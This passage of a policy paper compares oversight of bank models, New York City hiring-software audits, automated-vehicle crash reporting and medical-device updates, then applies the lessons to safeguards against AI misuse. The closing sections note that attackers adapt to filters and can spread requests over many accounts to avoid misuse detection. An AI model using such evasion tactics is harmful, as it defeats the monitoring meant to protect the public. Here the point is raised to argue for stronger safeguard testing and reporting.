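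The agencies base the revision on "supervisory experience and industry feedback". Examiners inspect many banks, so their judgement has some value, but they may also become used to the practices they see. Loss data would be a useful check. Researchers could compare banks just above the $30 billion line with banks just below it, before and after April 2026. If model errors became more common only at the smaller banks, that would suggest the guidance had been useful, though the test would be weak if many smaller banks kept following the guidance by choice. Comparing losses before and after 2011 would be misleading, because 2011 came soon after a financial crisis and losses would probably have fallen anyway.

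The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies plan to request information on both, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. Meanwhile, banks must choose suitable controls for these tools under their general risk management.

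This exclusion fits poorly with the theory that planning duties suit fast-moving technology, because the guidance omits a faster-moving technology than the one it covers. Advice to test a model and have independent experts challenge it could apply to a chatbot as well as to a model that forecasts defaults. The agencies may have worried that the details would not fit chatbots, whose answers often can't be compared with a later outcome.

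### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, after two delays. It covers software that uses AI or similar methods to score, rank or select people for jobs and promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

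Auditors calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

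The law also applies only if the software carries enough weight in the decision, for example because it counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of the software meets this test.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such software and some may have decided that theirs did not count. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

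Employers also have a financial reason to publish nothing. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500). If the chance of a fine were 1%, the expected cost would be $5,475. Publishing a bad result could expose the employer to a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more.

The audits that employers do publish may therefore make the software look fairer than it is. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study were above 0.8. In their own collection of 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024, they found that many tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose race or sex was missing. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above did not state their sex, all were women, and ten advanced. The women's selection rate would then be 50/150, and their impact ratio would fall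 from 0.8 to 0.67.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises the findings. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

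The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not show how many employers had failed to publish a required audit. *Null Compliance* says the law relies on complaints and gives the department no power to start its own investigations. The Comptroller found instead that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the possible problems the Comptroller had found.

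In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed these enforcement gaps among the main developments for employers. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. The city is starting to study the effects of hiring software about three years after it began requiring audits.

### Crash reports without mileage

In June 2021, NHTSA ordered named manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes. The order covers *driver assistance*, which can steer and control speed but requires a person to watch the road throughout, and *automated driving systems*, which are meant to do all the driving under certain conditions. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if either technology was in use within 30 seconds of it. The seriousness threshold is lower for automated driving systems, where property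 damage above a set amount can be enough.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 version adopted some changes the industry had asked for and wrote down practices companies already had to follow, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). The 2025 version dropped a one-day deadline, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and report less severe ones monthly. They also no longer have to file a report after a month without crashes.

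NHTSA's crash reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to make it permanent. NHTSA has since published crash data up to 15 May 2026.

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns against treating crash counts as rates. Suppose one company reports 30 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 10 crashes over 2 million. The first company has three times as many crashes but a lower rate, at three per million miles compared with five. Even these rates could mislead if one company drove on quiet suburban roads and the other in a crowded city centre.

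Crash counts also depend on how well a company monitors its cars. An automated taxi sends its operator detailed data within moments of a crash. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may hear about a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. A company with good monitoring can therefore look more dangerous than one that misses most of its crashes.

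Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report minor crashes of automated vehicles if the damage is below the threshold, so a fall in reported crashes after that date would not by itself show that the vehicles had become safer.

The reports are more useful for finding particular defects, which was the order's purpose. If three reports describe a car failing to notice the same kind of roadside barrier, NHTSA can investigate without knowing how far the fleet has driven. It would need mileage to judge whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, or whether last year's software is safer than this year's. It could ask companies for mileage on the same form.

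### Comparing the four regimes

| | Medicine | Banking | Hiring | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool | Licence, with optional plans for updates | Non-binding planning guidance | Published audits and notices | Reporting duty |
| Pace | Fast: authorised devices rose more than 12-fold from 2018 to mid-2025 | Gradual for traditional models, fast for generative AI | Use of the software is spreading quickly | Fast: driver assistance is already in millions of vehicles |
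| Agreed measure | Diagnostic accuracy, but seldom patients' health | Predictions compared with results | Impact ratio, with no minimum | Crashes, with no mileage |
| Regulated actors | Makers of more than 1,300 devices | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Unknown number of employers | Companies named in the order |
| Regulator's capacity | Can keep a device off the market | Examiners already supervise the banks | Small effort that relies on complaints | Can investigate and have defects fixed |

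These cases give only modest support to the case for matching oversight to how risks develop. The driving order changed most often; one agency could amend it, and it applied to a short list of companies. In medicine, the FDA found a sensible way to let devices change but took five years to finish the guidance. Banking guidance lasted 15 years because it was general, yet when the agencies revised it, they left out the fastest-moving technology. A flexible tool seems to help oversight keep pace only if the regulator is willing to apply it to new technology.

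Hiring rules show that an agreed measure is not enough on its own. The impact ratio has a precise formula and a widely known warning level, and persuasion researchers have no measure with both. The ratio still achieved little, because employers could decide that the law did not apply to them and no result counted as a failure.

Four cases are too few to show which trait made some regimes work better than others. The hiring law covered an unknown number of employers, had a regulator with few resources and set no minimum score, and any of these could explain its poor record. The regimes also pursue different goals, and nobody can say whether preventing a misdiagnosis is a greater success than preventing a crash. Comparisons within a sector would be more informative. Researchers could, for instance, compare recalls of similar medical devices with and without change control plans.

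### Weak rules and weak enforcement

When a regime disappoints, it is tempting to ask for more inspectors. Whether they would help depends on what would happen if everybody complied. A rough formula for the share of harm that a rule prevents is

s × c × e

where s is the share of harmful cases that the rule covers, c the share of those in which people comply, and e the share of harm that compliance prevents. Suppose a rule covers half the cases, 40% of the people covered comply, and compliance prevents 20% of the harm. The rule then prevents 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4% of the total. Perfect enforcement would raise that to only 10%. A better rule that covered 90% of cases and prevented 60% of the harm would reach about 22% with the same poor enforcement.

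New York City's law scores low on all three terms. Employers can put themselves outside its scope, which lowers s. Misrouted calls and careless reviews lower c. And e is low because an employer whose software selects women half as often as men can comply with the law by publishing that fact. Discrimination laws still apply to that employer. Better enforcement would fix only the misrouted calls and careless reviews.

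Cunningham and Witt describe a different approach in Illinois, where human rights law has forbidden discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026. That should raise e, because compliance now means not discriminating. But proving discrimination is much harder for investigators than checking whether an employer has posted a document, so the Illinois law depends more on enforcement than New York City's does.

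In medicine, the main weakness is the standard for clearing devices. A company can follow the 510(k) procedure exactly and sell a device that nobody has tested in a trial on patients. More FDA staff could review applications faster or more carefully, but they would still be judging whether a product resembles an older one. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data, which would change the standard while still letting devices reach patients early.

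The driving order has a similar limit, because even perfect reporting would give crash counts without the number of miles driven. In banking, the distinction between rule and enforcement hardly applies, because the guidance is not binding. Most of the serious weaknesses in these regimes were therefore in the rules themselves, and were visible in the text before anyone tried to enforce it.

### Which lessons apply to AI misuse

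All four sectors have something that regulators can identify and track. A hospital knows which scanner it owns, and the manufacturer can notify it of a recall. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. A medical device also has a stated purpose, which tells the FDA what to test. Even so, Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them. General-purpose models aren't limited to a stated purpose, so testing only their intended uses would miss much of the danger.

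The other large difference is that criminals change their methods to get round safeguards. Tumours do not adapt to a scanner the FDA has cleared, so an update to a medical device can pass a fixed set of test cases and remain reliable for years if patients stay much the same. A filter that blocks 95% of last year's attempts to misuse a model may block far fewer of this year's, even if neither the filter nor the model has changed. Plans for updating safeguards would therefore need to include tests against new attacks and require retesting when attackers' methods change.

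With that addition, change control plans would suit DNA screening well because the software has an identifiable maker and a narrow purpose. A regulator could approve in advance any update that caught at least as many secret test orders as the original version and raised no more false alarms. Companies could then add newly discovered threats within days. As in the Fibresolve plan, updates should be compared with the original standard as well as the previous version.

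For a hosted chatbot or coding model, a plan could let the developer tighten safeguards at once but require a review before it loosens them. Because tighter filters also hinder defenders, the developer should have to report how many legitimate requests its filters block. None of these measures would work for an open-weight model.

The hiring case is most relevant to persuasion, because people seldom complain about manipulation they do not notice, just as job applicants seldom complain about software they do not know an employer has used. A regulator that waited for complaints about chatbots would probably receive few and might conclude, as New York City's department did, that it had no evidence of widespread violations. Regulators would do better to base coverage on something outsiders can check, such as a chatbot's number of users, and to choose which companies to inspect rather than wait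 for complaints.

They should also keep audits in one public archive. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for hiring audits on company websites, and found that new audits often replaced old ones at the same web address. An archive would let researchers see whether a chatbot had become more manipulative over time. But persuasion has no equivalent of hiring's 0.8 rule of thumb for judging audit results.

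Reports of AI misuse need a measure of use for the same reason that crash reports need mileage. If one developer blocks 500 suspicious biology requests among a billion conversations and another blocks 100 among 50 million, the first has blocked 0.5 per million conversations and the second two per million. As with crashes, companies that look harder for misuse will also report more of it. But misuse can be harder to detect than a crash, which leaves a damaged car, because a careful attacker can spread requests over many accounts so that none of them looks suspicious.

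The extension of the deadline for serious crash reports from one day to five is probably a poor model for cyberattacks. A few extra days may give a car company time to send a more complete report. But an attacker exploiting a software flaw can reach new victims during those days, so the EU has good reason to require a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice later.

Effective challenge, a practice from banking, would be useful to AI developers if the experts who question a safety test can also delay a release. Under the banking guidance, banks should also consider what happens when several models share the same data or assumptions. That concern applies strongly to AI because many products share one underlying model.

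Banks have some experience with adversaries, because they use models to detect money laundering, and launderers adapt. The 2026 guidance replaced a separate 2021 statement on those models. Data on how quickly the models lose accuracy after criminals change their methods would help AI regulators decide how often to retest safeguards.

Comparing predictions with results is much harder to transfer. It could work for common scams and routine cyberattacks, where results come in every week, but not for biological weapons, because a year without an attack is such weak evidence of how high the risk is.
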